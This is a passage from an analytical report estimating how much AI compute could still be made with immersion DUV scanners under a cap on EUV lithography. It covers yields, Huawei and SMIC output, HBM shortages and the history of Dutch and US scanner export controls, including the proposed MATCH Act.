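Yield can matter far more than any of these. The cost of a working chip is the cost of the wafer divided by the number of good chips on it. If a wafer costs 45 percent more and has a third as many good chips, each good chip costs 4.35 times as much (1.45 × 3). This is consistent with what engineers told Asia Times, that 5nm chips made without EUV could cost several times as much. But the 40 to 50 percent premium in the Financial Times article might already include the yield loss, if SMIC's customers were paying for working chips rather than whole wafers.

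### Can a state simply pay?

If chips made without EUV were too expensive to produce in quantity, a cap could leave immersion scanners out. TechInsights comes close to this view in a 2026 analysis suggesting that China might keep developing N+3 out of national pride even if the process fails commercially. Costs have influenced SMIC's choices before. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that SMIC gave only a small share of its capacity to AI chips because poor yields on large Ascend dies made phone chips better business.

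But a process that loses money can still produce a lot of chips. Douglas Fuller, an expert on China's semiconductor industry, told the Financial Times in 2024 that 5nm production might happen "if money is no object". Patel and colleagues think ASML's older NXT:1980 scanners could probably make chips more advanced than 7nm if someone ignored the economics or subsidised production. According to TrendForce, China's central and local governments are already pressing chipmakers to expand advanced production. The American Enterprise Institute says SMIC and Huawei have been willing to absorb the extra cost.

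Chinese chip companies may not need much help. Huawei's Ascend line made a profit for the first time at a yield of nearly 40 percent, according to Tsai and Li in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*. Cambricon aims to ship 500,000 AI chips in 2026 despite a reported yield of 20 percent, and ByteDance has reportedly ordered about 200,000 in advance. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, reports that SMIC had record quarterly revenue of $3.19 billion. Most of SMIC's capacity is for older processes, so this doesn't show that its advanced chips are profitable, but it does give the company more room to absorb losses.

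AI chips also sell for enough to cover a high silicon cost. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the version of the Ascend 950 with high-bandwidth memory. Suppose SMIC charges $15,000 for a wafer, an invented figure. At a defect density of 0.2, the wafer would yield about 40 chips, each with around $380 of logic silicon. At a defect density of 0.6, it would yield only eight, and the logic silicon in each would cost about $1,900, still less than a tenth of the assumed price.

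The number of working chips has fallen by four-fifths, however, and a subsidy cannot restore it without more wafers. The factory can process more wafers only if it has enough scanners and other machines, so low yield limits output most when equipment is scarce. An EUV-only cap would let a state make up for poor yields by adding immersion scanners. If the cap covered those scanners too, the state could do this only until it reached the limit.

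Smaller dies are another way around the problem. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* suggests that combining them with advanced packaging could give Chinese AI chips reasonable yields, large volumes and commercial viability. The firm was less optimistic about N+3, where it assumed dies much larger than a phone chip's. Huawei has already moved to smaller dies with the 950, though at 400 mm² they are still almost three times the size of a phone processor.

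### What improves with practice

SMIC's 7nm process has improved quickly. The first phone processor made on N+2 measured 107 mm², so TD Cowen's figure of under 40 percent for the yield at launch implies more than 0.86 defects per square centimetre. By 2025, the implied density had fallen by more than half, to between 0.25 and 0.36.

The extra masks remain, but they lower yield less as each step adds fewer defects. Suppose every mask adds the same number of defects, and a 70-mask process with EUV has a defect density of 0.1. The 111-mask version without EUV would have a density of about 0.16. A 400 mm² die would yield 67 percent with EUV and 53 percent without it. If practice halved the defects per mask, the yields would rise to 82 and 73 percent. The gap would narrow from 14 points to 9 and would continue to narrow if both processes kept improving.

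Experience reduces the other penalties much less. Engineers can shorten queues and sometimes remove a mask, but an all-immersion process will still need more scanner hours, more deposition and etching, and more time per wafer than one that uses EUV. The design sets the alignment tolerances, so experience doesn't loosen them.

A chipmaker has to learn how to raise yield again when it moves to a finer process, which may explain the low yield on SMIC's 5.5nm pilot line. TrendForce described N+2 as still the most advanced Chinese process with the best stability and yield. Ahmad and Wagner expect each further step without EUV to be more expensive and leave less room for error.

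SMIC could avoid that cost by staying on an older process and making more chips with it. If the yield of a large AI die rose from 20 to 60 percent, the same number of wafers would produce three times as many working dies without any new scanners. Anyone who bases a cap on SMIC's early yields could therefore greatly underestimate how many working chips its existing machines will eventually produce.

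## How much AI compute could be made under an EUV-only cap?

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese factories could probably make enough logic dies for about ten times Huawei's current output, but they lack the memory to go with them. An EUV-only cap would not limit this spare logic capacity, or the immersion scanners that TSMC, Samsung and Intel own. How much the uncapped capacity matters depends mainly on how strict the cap is.

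### What Huawei makes now

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026. To compare designs, it converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's rated speed by that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second in FP8, an eight-bit number format. The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as about half an H100. The older Ascend 910C does not support FP8, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 in a sixteen-bit format.

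Epoch AI calculated its total from the memory that Huawei could obtain for each chip. The best AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but Huawei designed one version of the 950, the 950PR, to use slower memory that Chinese factories already make in large quantities. The last column of the table counts each 950 as half an H100 and assigns the rest of Epoch AI's total to the 910C.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
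|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Across Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Huawei's output is at most 6 percent of Nvidia's. The comparison leaves out other designers on both sides, such as Google and Cambricon.

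Huawei can't repeat all of this output because the 910Cs use up a stockpile of foreign HBM that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. Without the 910Cs or smuggled memory, the total falls to about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

H100-equivalents also measure only a chip's rated performance. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, and the Chinese company DeepSeek gave up trying to train a model on Ascend chips even after Huawei sent engineers to help. Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a chip can generate text, than on compute. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its 2026 output would equal about 0.5 percent of Nvidia's in compute but 1.4 percent in bandwidth.

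### Memory is the tighter limit

In 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Chinese HBM to support only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. They calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million if it had enough HBM for all its logic dies. They thought slower memory was unsuitable for leading AI models, but Huawei used it in the 950PR, which accounts for half of the units in Epoch AI's estimate.

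As a result, the 950PR has less memory bandwidth than the 950DT, at 1.6 terabytes a second compared with 4. That is enough for reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation per byte of data. Generating the answer needs more bandwidth because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, and its arithmetic units sit idle when the data arrives too slowly. Patel estimates that a stack of the newest HBM delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary DDR5 memory along the same length of chip edge delivers at most 0.13.

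Chinese HBM production is growing quickly from a low base. Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis forecast in which the Chinese memory maker CXMT goes from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Again assuming that Huawei has only Chinese HBM, Epoch estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so its total compute output is nearly 200 times as large. In 2028 the two ratios are 11 and 9, and the total gap is about 100 times, so weak chips would hold Huawei back almost as much as scarce memory.

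On this forecast, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents from Chinese HBM in 2028. Epoch AI also gives a rough, optimistic scenario for 2030, in which China has 18 times as much HBM wafer capacity as at the end of 2026 and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents.

More recent reports suggest that the memory limit may ease sooner. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM. *华为自研HBM突破封测瓶颈 昇腾产业链迎国产替代加速* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, cites analysts who say that Huawei's own HBM gets its speed from bonding whole wafers together and so doesn't need advanced lithography, but brokers' notes are weak evidence about production. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, writes that no Chinese maker is producing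 HBM in volume yet and that Huawei has not said where its supply comes from.

An EUV-only cap would do nothing to tighten this limit in China, since CXMT makes its memory without EUV.

### A ceiling for logic alone

Suppose China had all the memory and packaging it needed and used every advanced wafer for AI chips. The output would then depend on five numbers:

1. SMIC starts 60,000 advanced wafers a month, the SemiAnalysis forecast for 2026, or 720,000 a year.
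2. Each wafer has room for about 143 dies of 400 mm², the size in the Ascend 950, after losses at the edge. That makes 103 million dies.
3. Forty percent of the dies work, which leaves 41 million.
4. Each chip uses two dies, so there are 20.6 million chips.
5. Each chip is worth half an H100, for a total of 10.3 million H100-equivalents a year.

The ceiling is nearly 12 times Huawei's estimated output for 2026 and 45 percent of Nvidia's. Wafer capacity and yield are the least certain of the five numbers, and the ceiling is proportional to both.

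| Advanced wafers a month | Yield | H100-equivalents a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20% | 1.7 million |
| 20,000 | 40% | 3.4 million |
| 60,000 | 20% | 5.1 million |
| 60,000 | 40% | 10.3 million |
| 80,000 | 60% | 20.6 million |
| 100,000 | 60% | 25.7 million |

The first two rows use the upper limit that Nikkei's sources gave for current Chinese output, as TrendForce reported in February. Even 20,000 wafers a month at 40 percent yield would support almost four times Huawei's estimated output. The 60,000 figure in the main calculation also leaves out Huawei's own factories. In 2025 TrendForce cited a Financial Times report that three plants for Huawei's AI chips could together surpass SMIC's comparable lines once they reach full production.

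Memory accounts for most of the gap between the ceiling and actual output. At four HBM stacks per chip, the 20.6 million chips would need 82 million stacks. The 240,000 chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to build with Chinese HBM use just under 1 million. Packaging losses would lower the ceiling further, to 8.2 million H100-equivalents at the 80 percent packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes for older Ascends.

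Other products also use the wafers. At 40 percent yield, all the Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate need only about 3,100 wafers a month. The 910Cs would need another 4,100 if SMIC made all of their dies, which are larger and yield worse. As an illustration, if Huawei sold 40 million phones a year with SMIC processors, those would need about 11,000. The total is roughly 18,000 wafers a month. That is close to Nikkei's figure and suggests that much of the 60,000 is not yet in production.

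Patel and colleagues also think logic is plentiful. They write that 20,000 wafers a month could supply "millions" of Ascend dies a month. That figure must be wrong, because 20,000 wafers have room for only about 1.6 million of the 910C's large dies, even with no defects. They presumably mean millions a year.

### How many immersion scanners per unit of compute?

About 2.7 immersion scanners can match one EUV scanner on a single fine layer, but matching the EUV scanner's contribution to AI compute takes many more. Nvidia's Rubin chips use TSMC's N3P process, which fits 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 113 million for SMIC's N+3. It therefore takes about two N+3 wafers to hold as many transistors as one N3P wafer.

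An N3P wafer takes about 20 EUV exposures and 50 DUV exposures, if Patel's counts for 3nm apply. An N+3 wafer probably takes about 100 DUV exposures, a value between Jones's counts for 7nm and 5nm processes without EUV. The 1.98 N+3 wafers that replace one N3P wafer therefore need about 198 DUV exposures, about 148 more than the N3P wafer. An EUV scanner processes 220 wafers an hour and a DUV scanner processes 275, so a DUV scanner makes 25 exposures in the time an EUV scanner makes 20. The chipmaker therefore needs about six extra DUV scanners (148 / 25) for each EUV scanner it gives up.

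| What the chipmaker matches | N+3 wafers per N3P wafer | Extra DUV scanners per EUV scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 1 | 2 |
| Transistors | 2.0 | 6 |
| Transistors on working 400 mm² dies | 3.3 | 11 |
| Rated performance per area, Rubin and Ascend 950 | 8.2 | 31 |

The third row assumes that 67 percent of dies work with EUV and 40 percent without it. The last row compares the speed of the chips themselves per unit of logic area. Rubin performs 35 quadrillion four-bit (FP4) operations a second, and the Ascend 950 performs 2 quadrillion. If Rubin's two compute dies are both close to the 850 mm² maximum, it has about 2.1 times the logic area, so it is 8.2 times as fast per unit of area. Yield changes this row very little, because Rubin's dies are twice the size of Huawei's and lose more to defects.

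Density explains only a factor of two of that 8.2. Much of the rest comes from design, including the layout of the arithmetic units. Clock speed and power also matter, and they depend on both design and process. The ratio of 31 immersion scanners to one EUV scanner therefore describes Huawei today, and a more experienced designer using immersion could bring it down towards 11 or even six. If ASML's 131 immersion scanners from 2025 were used only to replace EUV for AI chips, they would replace about four EUV scanners at a ratio of 31 and about 22 at a ratio of six.

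### Stacking chips instead of shrinking them

Huawei's long-term plan for getting more out of immersion DUV is LogicFolding, its name for the two-layer stacking it introduced in the Kirin 9050 Pro phone processor. Chu (2026) reports in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* that this chip powers the Mate 90 Pro Max, while the Mate 90 and Mate 90 Pro use other Kirin chips.

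Huawei says the design raises density from 155 million transistors per square millimetre to 238 million, but this figure, like those in its roadmap, counts the transistors in both layers. The two dies are the same size, about 121 mm² each, according to 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a Chinese news report on the first photographs of the dies. Each square millimetre of silicon therefore holds about 119 million transistors, fewer than before. (Huawei's count is not comparable with the 113 million for N+3, which comes from the size of standard cells.)

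Stacking raises performance per chip much more than performance per wafer. According to Epoch AI, the folded Kirin can either run at a 13 percent higher peak clock speed or use 41 percent less power at a lower speed, but not both at once. If an AI chip gained 13 percent in speed, the same wafers would provide about 13 percent more compute, minus losses from failed bonding.

Huawei has also stacked little logic so far. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) describes the lower die as mostly cache and input-output circuits. AI chips are much harder to fold because they are larger and draw hundreds of watts, compared with about 10 for a phone chip. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of phone dies work, half of two-die stacks would work. At the same defect density, only about 1 percent of stacks made from 800 mm² dies would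 work. Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack logic on a much denser process.

Stacking memory directly on logic could matter more, because it would let bandwidth grow with the chip's area instead of its perimeter. Export controls do not cover most of the bonding machines needed for this, and a cap on scanners would not cover them either.

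The rest of Huawei's roadmap also relies on packaging. Huawei wants the Ascend 970 to be four times as fast as the 950, but the new process would increase density by only about 20 percent, so most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon in each package, which uses more wafers per chip. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has moved the training version of the Ascend 960 forward by three quarters but admits that supply can't keep up with demand. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) adds that another version will have twice the expected FP4 performance. Epoch AI expects the 960 to stay on N+3, so these changes raise the logic ceiling only if Huawei gets more performance from the same area.

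### The immersion fleets outside China

TSMC, Intel and Samsung have all run processes at or near 7nm without EUV, and a cap would make those processes more valuable. In the March 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why the whole industry couldn't return to 7nm if EUV scanners ran short. Nvidia's A100, a 7nm chip, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The much newer B100 performs a little over 1,000 trillion, only about three times as many, and some of that gain comes from better design.

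Dylan Patel replied that the real gap is much larger because AI models run on many chips at once (DeepSeek served its model on groups of 160). Data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and about a tenth of a terabyte a second between racks. Splitting the same work among more, weaker chips forces more data across the slow links. Patel cited Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations, which can differ 20-fold in speed on the same model even though their rated speeds differ only two- or threefold.

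The example is weaker than it looks, because Patel also says that Hopper and Blackwell use the same process node. The 20-fold gap therefore comes from networking and design, and chipmakers could apply some of those improvements to 7nm chips. Patel accepts that the industry might return to older processes if compute became valuable enough, and a strict cap would raise its value.

Factories outside China could add roughly 10.3 million H100-equivalents a year, the same as the Chinese ceiling, if they started 100,000 immersion-only wafers a month and made only A100s, a 2020 design. TSMC once reached that scale at 7nm. Each wafer has room for about 62 A100 dies. If 44 percent worked, which fits a mature process, the factories would make about 33 million chips a year, each equal to just under a third of an H100. TSMC processes about 1.3 million wafers a month across all its technologies, according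 to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, so 100,000 would be less than 8 percent of its total. Converting lines that now make other products would still take time and extra machines.

Chipmakers could also use immersion scanners to get more wafers out of the EUV scanners they were allowed to keep. If TSMC moved 10 of a 3nm wafer's 20 EUV exposures to immersion, each EUV scanner could process twice as many wafers. If it took four immersion exposures to replace each EUV exposure, each wafer would need 30 more exposures overall. The chips would still count as capped output because they need some EUV, but chipmakers could produce more of them than the cap's designers had planned for.

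### How the leak grows as the cap tightens

The table shows what share of total AI compute would come from chips made without EUV under four versions of a cap. It uses Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 as the starting level of capped output. This leaves out Google, Amazon and Meta, which are also moving their AI chips to TSMC's 3nm processes, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*. True capped output is therefore higher, and the percentages in the first three columns are somewhat too high.

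| Uncapped output a year | EUV output frozen | Halved | Cut by 90% | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 million (Ascends with Chinese HBM) | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 100% |
| 0.88 million (all Ascends in 2026) | 4% | 7% | 28% | 100% |
| 10.3 million (Chinese logic ceiling) | 31% | 47% | 82% | 100% |
| 20.6 million (the same, plus 100,000 wafers a month elsewhere) | 47% | 64% | 90% | 100% |

A freeze on EUV capacity would slow AI even if it did not cover immersion DUV scanners. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028 without a freeze. Under a freeze, Nvidia's 23 million plus the most China could produce would total only a third of that.

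The leak would grow over time, however. If Huawei made the 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, its share of the total would be 34 to 44 percent under a freeze on EUV output, and more than half if the cap had halved that output. A freeze on the number of scanners would be looser than a freeze on output, because better chip designs and faster scanners would keep raising the compute from each machine. Huawei's share and the cap's benefit would then both grow more slowly.

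If EUV production stopped completely, the number of chips that could still be made would matter more than the share. Even the smallest case in the table is 240,000 chips a year, enough for 29 of the 8,192-chip systems that Huawei plans to ship in 2026.

A ban could also end the memory shortage that now limits Chinese output. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would no longer have EUV-made processors to supply with HBM, and Nvidia's share of their 2026 HBM is 73 times what Huawei can get from Chinese makers. Nvidia's share would be enough for about 17.5 million Ascend 950s, or 85 percent of the Chinese logic ceiling. A ban would reduce HBM production somewhat, because the leading memory makers also use EUV. But unless it also controlled sales of the remaining HBM, it could raise uncapped output from the first row of the table most of the way to the third.

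## What happened when export controls tried to draw a line through DUV?

Nobody has yet capped immersion scanners, but the Netherlands and the United States have tried to keep some of them out of China while allowing sales of the rest. In 2023, the Dutch began restricting newer scanners but not slightly older ones. The Americans then set restrictions by buyer, so that a factory making 28nm chips could have a machine that a 7nm factory could not. Chinese chipmakers bought far more of the permitted scanners, and the US Congress is now considering a ban on all sales of immersion scanners to China.

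### A line at 1.50 nanometres

In June 2023, the Dutch government published the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023) in the Staatscourant, its official gazette. From 1 September, the rule required ASML to get a licence to export certain scanners outside the European Union. A scanner with a wavelength of 193 nm or more needed a licence if it could resolve features of 45 nm or smaller and its "dedicated chuck overlay", the overlay when the same machine prints both layers, was 1.50 nm or less.

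The resolution condition separates immersion scanners from dry ones. Officials calculate resolution with the Rayleigh formula and a k1 of 0.25, which gives 36 nm for an immersion scanner and 52 nm for a dry one. To reach 45 nm with 193 nm light, a lens needs a numerical aperture of about 1.07, and no lens can exceed 1 without liquid between it and the wafer.

The overlay condition covered the NXT:2000i and every later immersion model, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). It did not cover the NXT:1980Di, whose overlay Bits&Chips (2023) lists as 1.6 nm, 0.1 nm above the limit. Regulating overlay made sense because multipatterning requires a chipmaker to align many exposures on the same layer. But the rule applied to a scanner's rated maximum overlay, and the 1980Di can reach 1.2 nm if each wafer returns to the same table for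 each exposure.

The United States closed part of this gap in October 2023. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, covered scanners with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm. That range includes the NXT:1970i and 1980i. ASML builds both in the Netherlands, and US export controls normally apply to foreign-made equipment only if its American content exceeds a set share, usually 25 percent. For these scanners the bureau set the share at zero, so any American content was enough. The zero threshold applied only if the buyer would use the scanner to develop or make "advanced-node" chips, which for logic means 16nm or 14nm and below, and only if the exporting country had no equivalent control of its own.

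A Chinese factory that made older chips could therefore still buy a 1980i. Bits&Chips reported that Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, told analysts the machine was off limits to "a handful of fabs" but not to most Chinese customers. ASML expected no licences to ship the NXT:2000i and later models to China in 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *ASML Not Expecting Licenses for Several Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2024).

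The Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024) added the same overlay range to the Dutch control list in September 2024. Because the US rule did not apply where equivalent controls existed, ASML now needed a licence from the Dutch government instead of the US government to ship the 1970i and 1980i. ASML called this a technical change and did not change its financial outlook. The Dutch ministry expected nine licence applications at first and five a year after that. One licence can cover several machines, so these numbers did not limit how many scanners ASML could ship.

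| Rule | In force from | Overlay | ASML scanners | Chinese buyers cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch licence rule | September 2023 | Up to 1.50 nm | NXT:2000i and later | All, from 2024 |
| US rule | November 2023 | 1.50 to 2.40 nm | NXT:1970i and 1980i | Advanced factories only |
| Dutch extension | September 2024 | 1.50 to 2.40 nm | NXT:1970i and 1980i | Advanced factories only |
| MATCH Act | Not yet law | Any | All immersion models | All |

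### A rush for the permitted machines

The best evidence of what followed comes from the House Select Committee on the CCP, which the US House of Representatives set up to study competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The committee obtained sales data from ASML and four other toolmakers for an October 2025 report. The table shows China's share of ASML's machine sales, by number of units.

| Type of scanner | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
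|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry | 36% | 52% | 64% |

The Dutch overlay limit stopped China from receiving ASML's best immersion scanners, as its drafters intended. Between 2023 and 2024, Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero. But Chinese buyers switched to the NXT:1980i, nearly tripling their orders for it. That model is just outside the limit, and SMIC can use it to make 7nm chips.

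The controls explain only part of the rise. China's share of dry scanners, which the Dutch limits did not cover, also grew, by a factor of 1.8. Chinese companies were expanding their production of older chips in those years and would have bought more scanners anyway. But China's share of immersion scanners grew more, by a factor of 2.7, and fear of further restrictions probably accounts for some of the difference. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) attributed the boom in equipment sales to Chinese firms buying before governments closed more gaps.

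Buyers also had time to act. The Dutch government published its first rule two months before the rule took effect, and ASML then held a licence to ship the NXT:2050i and 2100i during the rest of 2023. The government revoked part of that licence around the end of the year, which affected only a small number of Chinese customers, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).

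China's share of ASML's revenue has since fallen. It was 36 percent in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports nearly a third for 2025, and *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (凤凰网, 2026) puts the share at about 20 percent this year. A decline would be expected after a period of buying ahead, though faster sales growth in other countries would have the same effect.

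### Why a list of buyers leaked

A rule that depends on the buyer works only if the machine stays with that buyer and does the declared work. Patel and colleagues found reason to doubt this at a SMIC site where a wafer bridge, an automated overhead track, links two factories. The US government lists one, which makes advanced logic for AI chips. The other officially runs older processes and can import equipment for them. A 7nm wafer could cross to the second factory for its most difficult exposures and then return, while the scanner stayed at the address on its import papers. Nobody outside SMIC can rule this out, though the bridge alone doesn't prove that it happens.

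The same analysis describes Pengjin High-Tech, an unlisted company that was building a cleanroom across the street from PengXinWei, the listed company that makes chips for Huawei. A buyer could also have equipment delivered to a warehouse and later move it to any factory. Patel and colleagues concluded that regulators should assume they can't control how anyone uses a machine once it is in China, and should treat all Chinese factories as interchangeable.

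The bureau had heard this warning during its 2023 public consultation, when one commenter pointed out that a Chinese chipmaker could resell a whole production line to a military supplier. The bureau replied that such transfers already needed its permission, and that toolmakers usually have staff on site helping to run the equipment. Neither safeguard does much to prevent a wafer bridge, because no machine is transferred and the staff work for toolmakers that want to keep their customers.

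New companies also appeared faster than officials could list them. SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn were among the top Chinese customers of all five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024, but the US government listed them only in December 2024. The House Select Committee on the CCP says Lam Research, an American maker of etching and deposition machines, may have shifted its sales toward companies that Washington had not yet restricted. Between 2023 and 2024, its revenue from those companies rose by about $2 billion, while its revenue from customers already restricted fell by about $900 million.

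SMIC could still get equipment after the United States listed it in 2020, because officials would by default refuse licences only for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm and below. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. Officials approved 110 and refused 22, and most of the rest were pending or returned without a decision. The committee thinks the approved exports were very likely not for advanced equipment. But the test is weak for immersion scanners, because the same model can print both 28nm and 7nm chips and so is not "uniquely required" for either.

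The controls still had some effect. The committee found that China's capacity for advanced logic had grown only a little since 2020, and Patel and colleagues also thought the restrictions had slowed progress. Losing the newest scanners probably reduced yield more than it reduced the number of wafers processed, because the NXT:2100i has only about half the matched overlay error of the 1980Fi.

Chinese chipmakers have reportedly narrowed this gap by fitting newer parts to older scanners. An export licence applies to a machine when it crosses the border, but owners can upgrade ASML's NXT scanners later. The Dutch rules also cover parts specially designed for the restricted scanners, but parts are easier to hide than a whole machine and are already being traded. According to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, China's EUV prototype reportedly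 contains parts from old ASML machines and from second-hand markets, where intermediaries conceal the buyer. Upgrades can improve a scanner's overlay, but changing its wavelength or aperture, which determine its resolution, is much harder.

### A ban on every immersion scanner

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in Congress in April 2026. The bill would replace both the overlay limit and the list of buyers with a ban on exporting immersion scanners to anyone in China, according to Tom's Hardware. It would also name five Chinese chip companies in the law itself and tighten the rules on servicing machines already in China.

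The MATCH Act would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules. If they didn't, the United States would claim jurisdiction over any equipment containing American technology, wherever it was built, according to The Next Web. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that an administration can change the current controls at any time, whereas only Congress could repeal a statute.

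Lawmakers narrowed the bill before the first vote. Karen Freifeld reported in April that they had dropped many restrictions, including a countrywide ban on one kind of etching machine, but kept a ban on foreign sales to certain factories of CXMT, SMIC and the memory maker YMTC. The immersion ban also stayed in the bill, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, as the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) records. In late November, 凤凰网 reported a plan to attach the bill to the annual defence act, with the wording still under negotiation.

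The Dutch government rejects the bill because it extends beyond US borders. A foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico in November that countries should set their own export rules and that measures reaching beyond a country's borders are "unacceptable between partners". Members of the Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress, arguing that the bill would undermine the technological lead it is supposed to protect. Prime Minister Rob Jetten has been seeking European support ahead of a vote in Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). As of early December, the bill is not law.

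The 150 days would give Chinese buyers another chance to stock up. At its 2025 rate, ASML would ship about 54 immersion scanners in that time. China would receive 14 to 38 of them if its share fell between its 2022 and 2024 levels. Under the assumptions Patel, Ahmad and Xie used for SMIC, 38 scanners could support nearly 70,000 wafers a month at 7nm, more than the total advanced capacity SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have in 2026. The Dutch could prevent this by refusing licences during the waiting period, but a government that opposes the bill has little reason to.

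### Would a ban speed up Chinese toolmaking?

ASML's main objection is that a ban would push Chinese companies to build their own scanners faster. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said so in October 2026, according to Stanciuc. ASML has an obvious interest in saying this, with up to $9 billion of sales at risk by the estimate in IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). But there is evidence for the claim.

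Chinese chipmakers have so far avoided domestic scanners whenever they could get ASML's. SMEE, a state-backed company founded in 2002, has sold almost none of its 90nm scanners. Toolmakers improve their machines by watching them process real wafers, as ASML did with TSMC, and a ban would give Chinese toolmakers customers with no alternative. The AI Futures Project reports that controls have already led to unusually high sales for Chinese suppliers of etching, deposition and cleaning machines.

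On the other hand, China was trying to build these machines long before the controls. A 2015 roadmap for "Made in China 2025" called for domestic immersion scanners by 2025 and EUV scanners by 2030. The latest round of the state's main chip fund is worth about $48 billion, and the House committee suspects that Chinese toolmakers already have as much money as they can usefully spend. Continued sales can also help those toolmakers. Patel and colleagues write that Chinese factories often install a domestic tool beside a Western one and run the same experiments on both. A ban would not end this practice, because China already owns plenty of ASML scanners for comparison.

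A ban would therefore probably speed up Chinese toolmaking, but from a very low level. Reported plans call for about five Chinese immersion scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Even if each processed 100 wafers an hour, which Raaijmakers considers the commercial minimum, all 25 would match fewer than eight of ASML's NXT:1980Fi machines. At the five wafers an hour assumed earlier for a Chinese prototype, their combined output would be less than that of one NXT:1980Fi. By comparison, China bought about 90 immersion scanners from ASML in 2024.

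The AI Futures Project expects Chinese scanners capable of 7nm production to reach large-scale commercial use in the mid-2030s. It starts from the date when China reached an early milestone and adds the time that ASML and its customers took to get from a similar milestone to 7nm production.

| Chinese milestone | Comparable milestone elsewhere | Years from there to 7nm | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
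| SMEE's founding, 2002 | First DUV research tool, 1988 | 30 | 2032 |
| SMEE's first 248 nm scanner, 2011 | ASML's first 248 nm scanner, 1991 | 27 | 2038 |
| Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | ASML's scanners of 2007 | 8 | 2033 |
| Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | ASML's scanners of 2007 | 11 | 2036 |

The eight years in the third row end in 2015, when ASML introduced a scanner capable of 7nm. The other rows end in 2018, when TSMC began 7nm production. Yuliangsheng is a subsidiary of the Huawei-linked toolmaker SiCarrier, and SMIC was reportedly testing its 28nm scanner in September 2025. (Tom's Hardware has named another company, Shanghai Aishengna, as the maker of China's first immersion scanner.)

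Each of the four forecasts relies heavily on one company's history, which limits what we can learn from them. ASML's dates depended partly on demand, since no customer was ready to make 7nm chips in 2012, however good the scanner. SMEE may not represent Chinese industry well either, since Yuliangsheng seems to have overtaken it within about three years of being founded. Chinese engineers can also copy designs that ASML had to discover, hire its former staff, and use AI for software and simulation. But ASML could rely on Zeiss for lenses, while Chinese companies make less than 1 percent of even the photoresists for DUV.

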